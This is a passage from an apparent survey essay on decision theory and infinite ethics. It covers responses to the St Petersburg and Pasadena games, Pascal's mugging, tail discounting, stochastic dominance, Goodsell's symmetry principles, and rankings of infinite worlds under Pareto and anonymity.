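Reckless theories have their own problems. Any reckless theory that satisfies a basic dominance principle must allow some prospects, such as the St Petersburg game, to be better than each of their possible outcomes. It also tends to value any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, though they are almost certain it is unattainable. They keep doing so even as success looks less likely.

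Uncertainty about ethics makes it hard to avoid recklessness. Suppose you give some credence to several moral theories, each with its own utility function, and you maximize expected utility while respecting any preference on which they all agree. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that your own utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. If one theory's utility function is unbounded, so is the sum, however little weight that theory gets. To remain timid, you would have to be completely certain that the reckless theories are false or handle moral uncertainty differently. Beckstead and Thomas largely leave non-transitivity for others to examine, but say that their results could reasonably make someone more confident in it.

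### Restricting the available prospects

Another option is to keep unbounded utility and consider only probabilities under which expected utilities exist. This restriction was also the best reply to Christiano's proofs.

*Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms along these lines. It admits the St Petersburg game as a "second-class citizen" and excludes versions in which the payoffs alternate in sign. It compares this to integration, where the sine function has no integral over the whole number line, but nobody concludes that the real numbers must be bounded. A commenter compares the proposal to excluding the elections that cause trouble and then claiming to have escaped Arrow's theorem that no voting system can meet certain conditions. The integration analogy is a good reason to tolerate gaps in a theory, but someone who gives the excluded games some credence still has to make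 decisions.

Goodsell argues that Jeffrey's objection that the bank can't pay doesn't justify the restriction. Even if the chance of payment falls towards zero as the prize grows, the expectation is still infinite when that chance falls slowly enough. If decision theory could guarantee that the expected number of happy lives is finite, it should also be able to guarantee that the expected mass of gold in the universe is finite, but whether that mass is finite is a question for physicists.

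Frank Hong and Martin Smith defend the restriction through a theory of knowledge. On their view, whatever you know has probability one, and you always know some limits on how good or bad the result can be. For example, you plausibly know that a fair coin won't land heads 100 times in a row, so 100 heads in a row has probability zero instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Goodsell replies that you know this better after seeing tails on the third toss, so it can't have been certain before.

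He also considers a dart thrown at a board. Unless the dart is certain to hit one of finitely many points, the board contains infinitely many separate regions that each have a positive probability. A bet could pay 1/p for hitting a region with probability p. Each region would then add one to the expectation, making it infinite. To exclude this bet, Hong and Smith need a reason why what you know about darts should limit the bets someone can offer you.

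### Discounting tiny probabilities

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. Suppose you ignore every outcome with a probability below one in a million. You would still count a donation's one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an epidemic. But the epidemic could start in any of 1,000 equally likely towns. If you list each town as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 100 million, so you ignore them all, and the donation becomes worthless just because you described it in more detail.

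If outcomes are described finely enough, the probability of each falls below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas call this a fatal flaw and construct a better version, tail discounting, which arranges outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at each end except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into equally good parts then makes no difference. If the threshold is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, the St Petersburg game is worth about 20 units.

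The rule makes too much depend on whether a probability falls just above or just below the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it. The rule also still allows some long shots. With a threshold of 0.00001, a prize with a probability of 0.000011 can outweigh any finite certainty if the prize is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that a vague threshold might help, because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

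Even tail discounting can give different results depending on whether acts are evaluated separately or as one policy. If ten million people each ignore an independent one-in-two-million risk of killing someone, they will cause five deaths on average. Applying the rule to whole policies would count this risk, but someone would then have to decide which acts belong to the same policy.

### Pascal's mugging and leverage penalties

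In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use strange powers to save a vast number of lives in return. If you think there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that this is true, the stranger can promise to save 10³⁰ people, which makes the expected gain 10¹⁰ lives. Similar cases arise in practice. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) discusses Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth's descendants might live the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing that future would be worth 10²² lives in expectation.

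Robin Hanson suggested that your credence in a claim should fall in proportion to the number of people whose fate supposedly depends on you, a rule known as a leverage penalty. The argument is that if each decision-maker controls the fates of N people whom nobody else controls, at most about one person in N can be a decision-maker. A claim to affect N people therefore loses a factor of N in probability, which cancels the factor of N in the stakes. Like Olum's penalty on large universes, this keeps the expected number of people affected finite.

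SSA produces such a penalty directly. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ people if the mugger is honest and 10¹⁰ if not, and exactly one person has your evidence in either case. SSA lowers the odds that the mugger is honest by a factor of 10⁹⁰, while SIA leaves them unchanged. The leverage penalty is therefore the doomsday argument applied to influence, and anyone who rejects that argument needs another reason to accept the penalty.

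The penalty also makes extraordinary influence almost impossible to discover. Even if the mugger parts the clouds and writes your name in the stars, you should still think a hallucination far more likely than a claim with a prior probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰. The penalty covers only the number of people affected, so a mugger could avoid it by promising one person happiness of unlimited intensity. Counting decision-makers gives no reason to think that promise less likely to be true.

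Christiano's impossibility proofs raise a more basic objection to leverage penalties. The proofs concern how someone would rank certain lotteries if they faced them, so lowering the probability of facing them doesn't remove the contradiction. A leverage penalty also can't change the chances in a St Petersburg game with a coin known to be fair. It may be a good response to strangers who make large promises, but it isn't a general theory of choice with unbounded utility.

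### Comparing differences

Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory compares two prospects state by state before taking an average. Prospect A is better than B if

Σ P(s) × [A(s) − B(s)]

is greater than zero, where A(s) and B(s) are their utilities in state s. The Petrograd game therefore beats the St Petersburg game by exactly one unit, and the Altadena game beats the Pasadena game by the same amount.

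The rule is especially useful to totalists. Suppose you can save one person, and the expected number of other people is infinite. Saving the person adds one life however many others there are, so the relative expectation is 1. This value doesn't depend on remote people, as it would under the bounded function U.

But the theory can't compare two independent St Petersburg tickets, because the states in which the first does better contribute infinity and those in which it does worse contribute minus infinity, so the total is undefined. It can't compare the Pasadena game with a fixed payment either, since subtracting a constant leaves a sum that still depends on the order of its terms.

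McCutcheon (2018), in *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations*, warns against filling such gaps by pricing these gambles, because anyone who does is open to a Dutch book, a series of bets that guarantees a loss. McCutcheon amends Colyvan's theory and notes that the amended version never ranks one gamble above another with the same probabilities of the same payoffs. But its followers become inconsistent over time if they assign an infinite expectation to a gamble they actually face.

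The published version of McCutcheon's paper (2021) therefore adds an anthropic argument that such gambles have finite value. Its premises are that you give some positive probability to the theory that there is a limit on the expected utility of every possible gamble, and that there is a limit on how much utility can accrue in a given time. Brandon Carter's principles of anthropic reasoning then put upper and lower bounds on the value of gambles advertised as having no expectation, even if you give some probability to the hypothesis that all the advertised prizes would be paid.

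Any positive chance of an infinite expectation normally makes the whole expectation infinite. The doomsday argument suggests how anthropic evidence could help avoid this. If utility accrues at a limited rate, enormous prizes take an enormous time to enjoy. Finding yourself before the gamble, rather than during the long period of enjoyment, would then be evidence that the prizes are limited. A crude version of this reasoning would also make you doubt that a fair coin was fair. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* presents a version it calls truer to Carter, in which your estimate of a chance never leaves the range you originally thought possible. If you know the coin is fair, your estimate stays at 1/2.

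The premise about time is plausible for beings like us. The premise about gambles requires only a positive credence, which is much less than certainty that utility is bounded. But if the argument works the way the doomsday argument does, people who accept SIA have reason to resist it.

### Stochastic dominance and background uncertainty

Tarsney replaces expected utility with a much weaker requirement. Prospect A stochastically dominates B if, for every level of value, A is at least as likely as B to reach it, and A is more likely to reach at least one level. Choosing a dominated option is impermissible, but any other choice is permissible.

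The rule seems too weak at first because it does not rank one unit for certain against a half chance of three units. The certain option is more likely to yield at least one unit, but the gamble is more likely to yield at least three, so neither dominates.

Tarsney points out that someone who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about the value that their choice doesn't affect. Suppose this background value is equally likely to be above or below zero, and its probability density falls by a factor of e for every 10 units away from zero. The total then has a 50 per cent chance of being at least one unit if you take the certain unit, and about a 52 per cent chance if you take the gamble. The gamble also makes the total more likely to reach any other given level. It now dominates, so you are required to take it.

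Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty, an option with a higher expectation can come to dominate its rival. This is harder when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of a vast prize. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 1.5 trillion units has an expectation of 1.5 units. For this gamble to dominate a certain payoff of one unit, the probability density of the background payoff must fall by a factor of e no faster than once every 1.7 trillion units. A person with less uncertainty than that may refuse the gamble. The theory thus separates ordinary risks from Pascal's mugging without a fixed probability threshold.

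It also makes remote people relevant to choices that don't affect them, which Tarsney accepts and defends. The effect is milder than under bounded utility because, when the expectations are finite, background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expectation compulsory, but not the one with the lower expectation.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to say that neither option is better whenever neither dominates, and recommends using dominance as a backup when expected values fail. This gives the usual verdicts in ordinary cases and still ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game. But it doesn't prevent Pascal's mugging, since the mugger's offer can have a finite expectation. Avoiding Pascal's mugging was one of Tarsney's main reasons for replacing expected value altogether.

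### Giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle

Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and most of orthodox decision theory but gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The reason is a conflict that arises when two St Petersburg games are played with the same sequence of coin tosses, one starting at the first toss and the other at the second. The games offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. But if you learn that the second game pays 2ⁿ, then the first pays either 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹ with equal probability, which is worth 2ⁿ + 1. The first game is therefore better by one unit whatever the second one pays, so the Countable Sure Thing Principle implies that it is better overall.

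*Decision theory unbound* (2024) presents a theory without that principle. Goodsell's theory keeps these assumptions:

- "At least as good as" is transitive and applies to every pair of prospects.
- Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- A prospect that stochastically dominates another is better.
- Expected utility ranks prospects with finitely many outcomes.

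Goodsell proves that these assumptions are consistent. The proof counts any payoff above some level t as t and any payoff below −t as −t, which gives each prospect a finite expectation. One prospect ranks at least as high as another if this expectation is at least as great for every sufficiently large t. This leaves some pairs unranked. A standard device from set theory extends the ranking to all pairs, but doesn't specify how the remaining pairs are ranked.

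Even when expected utility is finite, the assumptions don't imply that prospects should be ranked by it. Suppose a prospect pays n with probability 1/2ⁿ for each positive integer n. Its expectation is 2, but its expectation after any cutoff is below 2, so this ranking places it below a guaranteed 2. The assumptions also allow ranking the two as equal.

The drawback of giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle is that foreseeable losses like Lin's remain possible. Goodsell's best reply is that the principle resembles other rules that work for finite cases and fail for infinite ones. The consistency proof also shows that we can give it up and keep dominance and ordinary expected utility.

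### What symmetry fixes

Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, strengthens this theory with three principles:

- Shift: adding the same amount to every payoff of two prospects doesn't change which is better.
- Dilation: multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change it either.
- Negation: reversing the sign of every payoff reverses the ranking.

These principles compare prospects with different outcomes, so they do not follow from the fact that the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Changing the scale only gives the same outcomes new numbers. The principles go beyond the earlier assumptions, and Goodsell proves that the two are consistent.

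They assign a value to an alternating St Petersburg game that pays −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on:

1. Call the game A. Half the time it pays −2. The rest of the time it is a copy of A with every payoff multiplied by −2.
2. Suppose A is better than a guaranteed −1/2. By dilation and negation, the multiplied copy is worse than a guaranteed 1.
3. A is then worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This contradicts step 2.
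4. Supposing that A is worse than −1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so A is worth exactly −1/2.

By negation, the earlier prospect of 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, whose lives are good for odd n and bad for even n, is worth half a happy life. Cutoffs alone can't give the prospect a single value, because its expectation keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3 as the cutoff rises.

The Pasadena game needs one more assumption, continuity, which roughly says that changes with a vanishingly small expected size can't reverse a ranking. Goodsell makes each loss in the game slightly larger, so that it matches the gain before it. This lowers the expectation by (1 − 1/2) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …. The bracketed terms are all positive, so they sum to ln 2 in any order. The symmetries imply that the altered game is worth zero, so the original is worth ln 2, or about 0.69.

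With continuity, the principles also imply relative expectation theory. They justify another method too, which subtracts the chance of losing at least z from the chance of gaining at least z and adds up the differences over all z. For the prospect of n people with probability 6/(π²n²), with good lives for odd n and bad lives for even n, this gives about 0.42 happy lives, the same as adding the worlds in order of population. This order isn't arbitrary, because the size of a payoff, unlike its position in a list, is part of the prospect.

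The proof's weak point is its assumption that every pair of prospects is comparable. Someone who thinks that A is not better than, worse than, or equal to −1/2 can reject the last step. The symmetries still determine what A's value must be if it has one, which the sums could not do.

The table compares the repairs. The figures for bounded utility use K = 10¹⁰ and give the number of guaranteed happy lives that would be equally good. Tail discounting uses a threshold of 1/2²⁰. The leverage penalty applies to the population cases only if their probabilities are credences and not known chances.

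| Repair | St Petersburg | Pasadena | n people with probability 6/(π²n²), all lives good | 2ⁿ people with probability 1/2ⁿ, lives bad when n is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | About 33 | About 0.69 | About 14 | About 0.5 |
| Restricted prospects | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Tail discounting | About 20 | About 0.7 | About 8.5 | Between 1/3 and 2/3, depending on the threshold |
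| Leverage penalty | No help | No help | About 1.4 | 1 |
| Relative expectations | Worse than Petrograd by 1; better than any fixed payment | Worse than Altadena by 1; not comparable with a fixed payment | Better than any fixed population | Not comparable with a fixed population |
| Stochastic dominance, without background uncertainty | Worse than Petrograd; a large fixed payment is a permissible alternative | Worse than Altadena; most fixed payments are permissible alternatives | A large fixed population is a permissible alternative | Most fixed populations are permissible alternatives |
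| Goodsell's theory with symmetry and continuity | Better than any fixed payment | ln 2, about 0.69 | Better than any fixed population | 1/2 |

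## Infinitarian paralysis and the ranking of infinite worlds

Most repairs to expected utility theory assume that every outcome has a finite value and only the expectation is infinite. But if infinitely many people have good lives, the total value of that single outcome is already infinite. Capping utility doesn't help, because an outcome with infinitely many good lives is already at the cap, so saving one more person adds nothing.

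### The argument for paralysis

Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. The argument has four premises:

1. The world contains infinitely many locations of value, such as people or moments, and infinitely many of them have at least some fixed positive value. (Without the fixed minimum, the values could be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with a total of one.)
2. The value of a world is the sum of the values at its locations.
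3. Anything we do changes the value at these locations by a finite amount overall.
4. Adding a finite number to an infinite one, or subtracting it, leaves the infinite number unchanged. This is a rule of cardinal arithmetic, which treats two collections as equally large if their members can be paired off.

If the world contains infinitely many good lives, the total value is infinite whatever we do, so a theory that ranks acts by total value ranks all our acts equal. Saving five people is no better than saving one. If there are also infinitely many bad lives, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, and the theory doesn't rank our acts at all. Carlsmith reports in *On infinite ethics* that Bostrom thought this "should count as a reductio by everyone's standards".

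Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, supports the first premise with measurements suggesting that space is flat, which fits an infinite universe, and with the theory of eternal inflation. But even someone who is almost sure that the universe is finite has the same problem, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite total makes the expected total infinite for every act.

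The argument also applies to people who aren't utilitarians. Many people think that rights and promises can outweigh welfare, but that a lifeguard with no special duties should save five swimmers instead of one because that does more good. If "more good" means a larger total, this reason no longer holds in an infinite world, whether the good is happiness, knowledge or something else. A theory that gives totals no weight isn't subject to the argument, but Carlsmith points out that even virtue ethicists need some way to choose between infinite worlds.

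The second premise is the easiest to reject. Carlsmith suggests looking at how much welfare an act adds rather than at the world's total welfare, much as relative expectation theory does for prospects.

This answers the original argument whenever two worlds differ in finitely many places, but it gives no guidance when they differ in infinitely many. It also requires knowing which person or place in one world corresponds to which in the other.

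### Why Pareto and full anonymity conflict

Two principles seem obvious for comparing worlds that contain the same people. Under the Pareto principle, a world is better than another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Under full anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same pattern of welfare and differ only in who occupies each place in it.

In an infinite population, these principles contradict each other. Suppose there is one person for every integer. In World 1, everyone numbered 0 or below has welfare 1 and everyone else has welfare 0. World 2 is the same except that person 1 also has welfare 1.

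| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| World 2 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

1. World 2 is better for person 1 and worse for no one, so by Pareto it is better.
2. Each person in World 2 has the welfare that the person one place to the left has in World 1. World 2 is therefore World 1 shifted by one step, and by full anonymity the two are equally good.

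Askell discusses a more dramatic case, adapted from Joel David Hamkins and Barbara Montero, in which person n has welfare n and everyone then gains one unit. This again shifts the original pattern by one step. Carlsmith notes that someone who accepts full anonymity must be indifferent here even to harming every person by a million units.

Most theorists keep Pareto and reject full anonymity. This seems right, since it is hard to believe that helping infinitely many people without making anyone worse off achieves nothing. But Carlsmith points out that a third world, World 3, with the same pattern but entirely different people, seems exactly as good as World 1 and, for the same reason, exactly as good as World 2. It can't be both if World 2 is better than World 1.

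The usual reply is that World 3 is incomparable with the other two, meaning it is neither better nor worse than either of them, nor equally good. Someone who accepts this might pay a dollar to replace World 1 with World 2, then swap World 2 for World 3 and World 3 for World 1, ending up where they started with a dollar less. They could avoid the loss by refusing the last swap, but then their earlier trades would affect how they treat worlds they still regard as incomparable.

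### How much of a ranking can survive

A weaker principle, finite anonymity, applies only when finitely many people exchange places. It is consistent with Pareto, because if one person loses from such an exchange, another must gain. Luc Lauwers objects that it requires too little. In an example that Askell reports, a rule based only on the welfare of every second person in a sequence satisfies finite anonymity, even though it treats 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5, 1, 5, 1, … as equally good.

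Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, prefer a different kind of impartiality. Their Permutation Invariance requires that if one world is at least as good as another, this remains true when we relabel the people in both worlds in the same way. It applies to rankings of worlds, unlike the principle of the same name for credences that Dorr and Arntzenius rejected. Permutation Invariance is consistent with Pareto, but Goodman and Lederman give a short proof, credited to Askell, that no complete ranking satisfies both.

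Let A and B be two infinite groups with no members in common, and let Alice belong to A. In World A only the members of A are happy, and in World B only the members of B are happy. World A⁻ is the same as World A, except that Alice is unhappy.

1. Relabel everyone so that groups A and B trade places. World A becomes World B and the reverse. If one were better than the other, it would also be worse, so neither is better.
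2. Suppose they are equally good. By Pareto, World A is better than World A⁻, so World B is also better than World A⁻.
3. Now relabel everyone so that group B trades places with the happy people in World A⁻. Since World B is better than World A⁻, World A⁻ must also be better than World B, which is a contradiction.

World A and World B are therefore incomparable. Goodman and Lederman also find a ranking that adds up the differences in welfare person by person and compares two worlds only if the result doesn't depend on the order of addition. They prove that no other ranking that satisfies Pareto, their impartiality principle and one further axiom can compare more worlds. The axiom requires that the ranking of two worlds stay the same when each person's welfare in both is averaged with their welfare in a third world. The proof covers worlds in which people have only finitely many different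 levels of welfare.

In such worlds, outcomes are incomparable under the ranking if infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. For example, if a treatment saves a million people on each of infinitely many planets but requires pricking one other person's finger on each, the treated and untreated worlds are incomparable. Askell reaches a similar conclusion from somewhat different axioms and argues that incomparability between infinite worlds is ubiquitous.

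### Rankings that nobody can write down

People who accept only finite anonymity can have a complete ranking, but not a usable one. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no continuous ranking satisfies both Pareto and finite anonymity, where "continuous" means that very small changes in everyone's welfare don't make a sudden difference to the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra later showed that no formula can represent such a ranking by giving each world a real number, even without continuity. There isn't enough room on the number line, even if people can only be happy or unhappy:

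1. Label each person with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let world r be the world in which exactly the people with labels below r are happy.
2. Make one more person happy in world r. By Pareto its value rises, which leaves a gap on the number line between the old value and the new one.
3. If s is greater than r, infinitely many people are happy in world s but not in world r. By finite anonymity we can suppose that the extra person in step 2 was one of them. World s is still better than the improved world r, so the gaps for r and s don't overlap.
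4. Each gap contains a fraction, so there must be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. But there are more real numbers than fractions.

Worlds can be ranked without assigning them numbers, and Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. Askell explains that the proof relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. William Zame and Lauwers proved independently that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so it can't guide choices.

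Economists are still working out how much of the Pareto principle a formula can satisfy. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, study a version that applies only if nobody loses and all but finitely many people gain. They prove that a formula can satisfy both this version and finite anonymity exactly when the possible levels of welfare contain no set ordered like the integers, which have no lowest or highest member. The levels 1, 2, 3, … meet this condition, but the fractions between 0 and 1 do not, because they include the sequence …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, …, which continues forever in both directions. When the condition fails, complete rankings still exist, but again nobody can construct one.

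For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, their formula ranks one world above another if it has fewer people at level 1, uses level 2 to break ties, and so on. It even satisfies full anonymity. But the comparison stops at the first level that infinitely many people occupy. If infinitely many people are at level 1 in both worlds, the worlds rank equal, even if everyone else is at level 2 in one and level 1,000 in the other. The formula shows that the principles are consistent, but it can still lead to paralysis.

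### Adding up welfare by place

The other way to get more comparisons is to consider how value is arranged. Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing the total value of two worlds inside a region that grows evenly in all directions from a starting point. One world is better if, for every starting point, its total eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount. Carlsmith calls this approach expansionism and links it to later work by Arntzenius and Hayden Wilkinson. Economists have a similar rule for time, the overtaking criterion, under which a world is better if its running total eventually stays ahead.

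Suppose one new person is born every year forever, and a health service can cure either every third person or every fourth. After n years the first policy has cured about n/3 people and the second about n/4. The first policy's lead of about n/12 keeps growing, so it is better. But Goodman and Lederman's ranking does not order the two policies, because each cures infinitely many people whom the other would leave ill.

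But one world can be better than another at every time or place and still be worse for every person. Carlsmith adapts an example from James Cain in which an infinite line of immortal people all start out happy. On day 1 the first person becomes sad forever, on day 2 the second does, and so on. On any given day, finitely many people are sad and infinitely many are happy. Yet every person has finitely many happy days followed by infinitely many sad ones. If we reverse happiness and sadness, each day looks worse but each life is infinitely better.

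Finite lives can produce the same conflict. Suppose people occupy a room one after another forever, and each can live either for 100 years at a welfare of 1 per year or for 1,000 years at 0.9 per year. The short lives give more welfare in every year, but each person gets 900 units from a long life and only 100 from a short one. Larry Temkin and Carlsmith give priority to what is better for each person over what is better at each time. Arntzenius takes no firm side, and doubts that we are likely to face a choice in which it matters.

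Under expansionism, a change that nobody notices can also make a world better. Consider an infinite line of happy planets that never interact. If someone moves them 10 per cent closer together, a large enough region contains about 11 per cent more happiness. The gain grows without limit as the region expands, so it outweighs any finite number of new planets full of suffering. Carlsmith thinks this looks wrong, but still tentatively prefers expansionism to the alternatives.

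The choice is between a ranking that counts pointless rearrangement as an improvement and one that can't rank curing every third person above curing every fourth. The second problem seems worse, because many more people recover in any long period if every third person is cured. But the planet example is a good reason not to treat density as valuable in itself. The two approaches agree when an act affects finitely many people and moves nobody, so the dispute matters only if our acts can have infinite effects.

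Expansionists have their own version of the measure problem, because relativity allows no unique way to grow a region evenly through space and time.

### Hyperreal totals

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) gives infinite worlds totals that can differ, using hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. Each hyperreal total is represented by a sequence of running totals. If one person comes into existence every year and everyone has welfare 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and Ord calls this infinite number ω. If everyone has welfare 2, the total is 2ω. If the first person has welfare 0 and everyone else has welfare 1, the total is ω − 1, so one person's loss still lowers the total.

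These totals satisfy Pareto and finite anonymity, but they depend on where the counting starts. If we return to the people at the integers and count outwards from person 0, World 1 contains n + 1 happy people within n steps and World 2 contains n + 2, so their totals are ω + 1 and ω + 2. If we count World 2 outwards from person 1, its total is also ω + 1. The gain shows up only if we use the same starting point for both worlds.

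Delaying a sequence can also lower its total by an infinite amount. Inserting an empty year at the start of 1, 2, 3, … gives 0, 1, 2, 3, …, whose total is lower by ω. Ord defends this result on the grounds that taking one unit from every year of the original sequence produces the same sequence, which is worse by the Pareto principle.

Some hyperreal totals depend on the choice of ultrafilter, which nobody can fully specify. An ultrafilter is a consistent decision about which sets of positions count as "large", and two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at a large set of positions. Either the odd positions or the even ones form a large set, but not both. If the values in a world add up as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2, and so on. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the odd positions are large and −ω/2 if the even ones are, so the choice of ultrafilter determines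 whether this world is better or worse than an empty one.

Ord avoids choosing an ultrafilter arbitrarily by accepting only comparisons that hold for every ultrafilter. This ranks sequences exactly as the overtaking criterion does. Using hyperreals therefore adds no further comparisons between worlds, but it does give a measure of how much better one world is than another, which we need to compare prospects.

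### Averages and discounting

We can avoid infinite totals by averaging welfare over the first n people and letting n grow. A world where everyone has welfare 2 then ranks above one where everyone has welfare 1. But changing the welfare of finitely many people never changes the limit, so the original paralysis returns. Some worlds also have no limiting average. If welfare follows the sequence 1, −3, 5, −7, …, the average alternates between 1 and −1.

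The average also depends on the order in which people are counted. If infinitely many people have welfare 2 and infinitely many have welfare −1, alternating between them gives an average of 1/2, while counting three people at −1 for every one at 2 gives −1/4.

Averages work better in worlds that are enormous but finite. If N people have an average welfare of a, adding someone with welfare w changes the average by (w − a)/(N + 1). A large N shrinks every act's effect by about the same factor, so acts with small effects rank much as they would if we added up the differences between each new life's welfare and a. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, conclude that arguments based on the size of future populations may succeed in practice even if value isn't additive.

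Economists often discount future welfare instead. At 1 per cent a year, one unit of welfare every year forever has a total value of 100. But a life 1,000 years from now then counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today, which violates even finite anonymity. Discounting by date also doesn't help if infinitely many people are alive at once.

*Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* lists a less drastic version called limit-discounting, which Adam Jonsson and Mark Voorneveld developed. It compares two worlds by their discounted difference in value as the discount rate approaches zero, so a life in 1,000 years counts fully. If the first world is better than the second by 1, −1, 1, −1, … in successive years, the discounted difference approaches 1/2, so the first world ranks higher.

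We could also give more weight to people who are easier to specify, as UDASSA does for credences. Carlsmith objects that the happiness of a few favoured people could then outweigh infinite suffering. With the house-number code used earlier, the first three houses have a combined weight of 3/4 and all the others share 1/4, so one happy person in each of the first three houses would outweigh an equally unhappy person in every other house.

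The table applies these rules to the history in which one person comes into existence each year. Everyone has a welfare of 1 unless a column changes it, and each cure or rescue adds one unit.

| Rule | Saving one person born in year 1,000 | Raising everyone from 1 to 2 | Curing every third person instead of every fourth | The same lives, but with a birth every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple total | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
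| Differences between people, in any order | Better | Better | Incomparable | Equal |
| Growing periods of time | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| Hyperreal total by date | Better by 1 | Better by ω | Better by about ω/12 | Better by about ω |
| Average per person | Equal | Better | Better | Equal |
| Discounting at 1% a year | Better by 0.00005 | Better by 100 | Better by about 8 | Better by about 100 |

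### Counting only what we can affect

Many choices don't require a ranking of whole worlds, as Tarsney and Wilkinson argue in their 2025 chapter *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. According to the essay *Eternal Futures and Finite Agency*, they divide the universe into a finite part that our acts can affect and an infinite part that stays the same whatever we do. We can then compare acts by their totals in the finite part. Saving five people instead of one adds four lives, whatever is happening in distant galaxies. This division is plausible because the limited speed of light prevents us from influencing most of an infinite universe.

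The essay's objection is that if the future is as real as the present, nothing we do can change it. This doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because affecting the future only requires that what happens later depends on what we do now, and that can be true even if all times are equally real.

Unpredictable effects are a greater difficulty. Saving someone changes who meets whom and which children they have, and these changes could continue forever. Suppose you save a million people, and each later year turns out one unit better or worse at random than it would have been. The running total of these differences is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. So neither world stays ahead permanently, despite the initial million lives. Giving more weight to larger and longer leads doesn't help, because the weighted total keeps changing sign too.

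This is a problem for comparing the actual outcomes, but not for deciding what to do. When you choose, the expected difference is a million lives now and zero in every later year. If only predictable effects count, a finite calculation shows that the act is clearly better.

The method fails when the predictable effects are infinite. If an institution will save one person every year forever, no finite part of the future contains all of its effects. Comparing it with a single rescue of a trillion people therefore requires a rule for ranking infinite worlds. The overtaking criterion ranks the institution higher because, after a trillion years, the total number of people it has saved is always greater.

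A policy's expected effect can be infinite even if the future is certain to be finite. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant h, the expected future lasts about 1/h years. Ord points out that if h is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the expected length is infinite, because very low risks contribute so much to the average. A policy that makes every remaining year slightly better then has an infinite expected benefit.

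Carlsmith describes two other ways an act could have infinite effects. First, new physics might allow people to create other universes or computers that never stop. Second, evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. Suppose you must choose between a holiday and a $5,000 donation that would save a life, and infinitely many people very like you face the same choice. Your donation is evidence that they all donate, so it counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Expansionism favours donating, because each region gains more from the lives than it loses from the holidays. Under Goodman and Lederman's ranking, the two worlds are incomparable.

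### Fanaticism and distortion

Beckstead and Thomas pointed out that reckless theories tend to rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite payoff. Bostrom calls this the fanaticism problem. Such a theory implies that we should give up a guaranteed utopia lasting trillions of years for a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an infinite one, even if the attempt also meant torturing a billion people. The problem is more severe than Pascal's mugging because any positive probability is enough, however large the finite loss.

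Carlsmith describes a rule, similar to one Bostrom considered, that maximizes the probability of a world with infinite happiness and finite suffering, minus the probability of a world with infinite suffering and finite happiness. Under this rule, one slightly happy lizard that lives forever is as good as an infinite heaven. If everyone in heaven gets a speck of dust in their eye once, heaven contains both infinite happiness and infinite suffering, so it no longer counts as a success. Someone following the rule would give up this heaven for a tiny chance of the lizard, even if the likely alternative was eternal torture for infinitely many people who each get one lick of a lollipop.

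Hyperreal values avoid that absurdity because they distinguish between infinite worlds. They don't avoid fanaticism, since ω/10¹⁰⁰ is still greater than every finite number.

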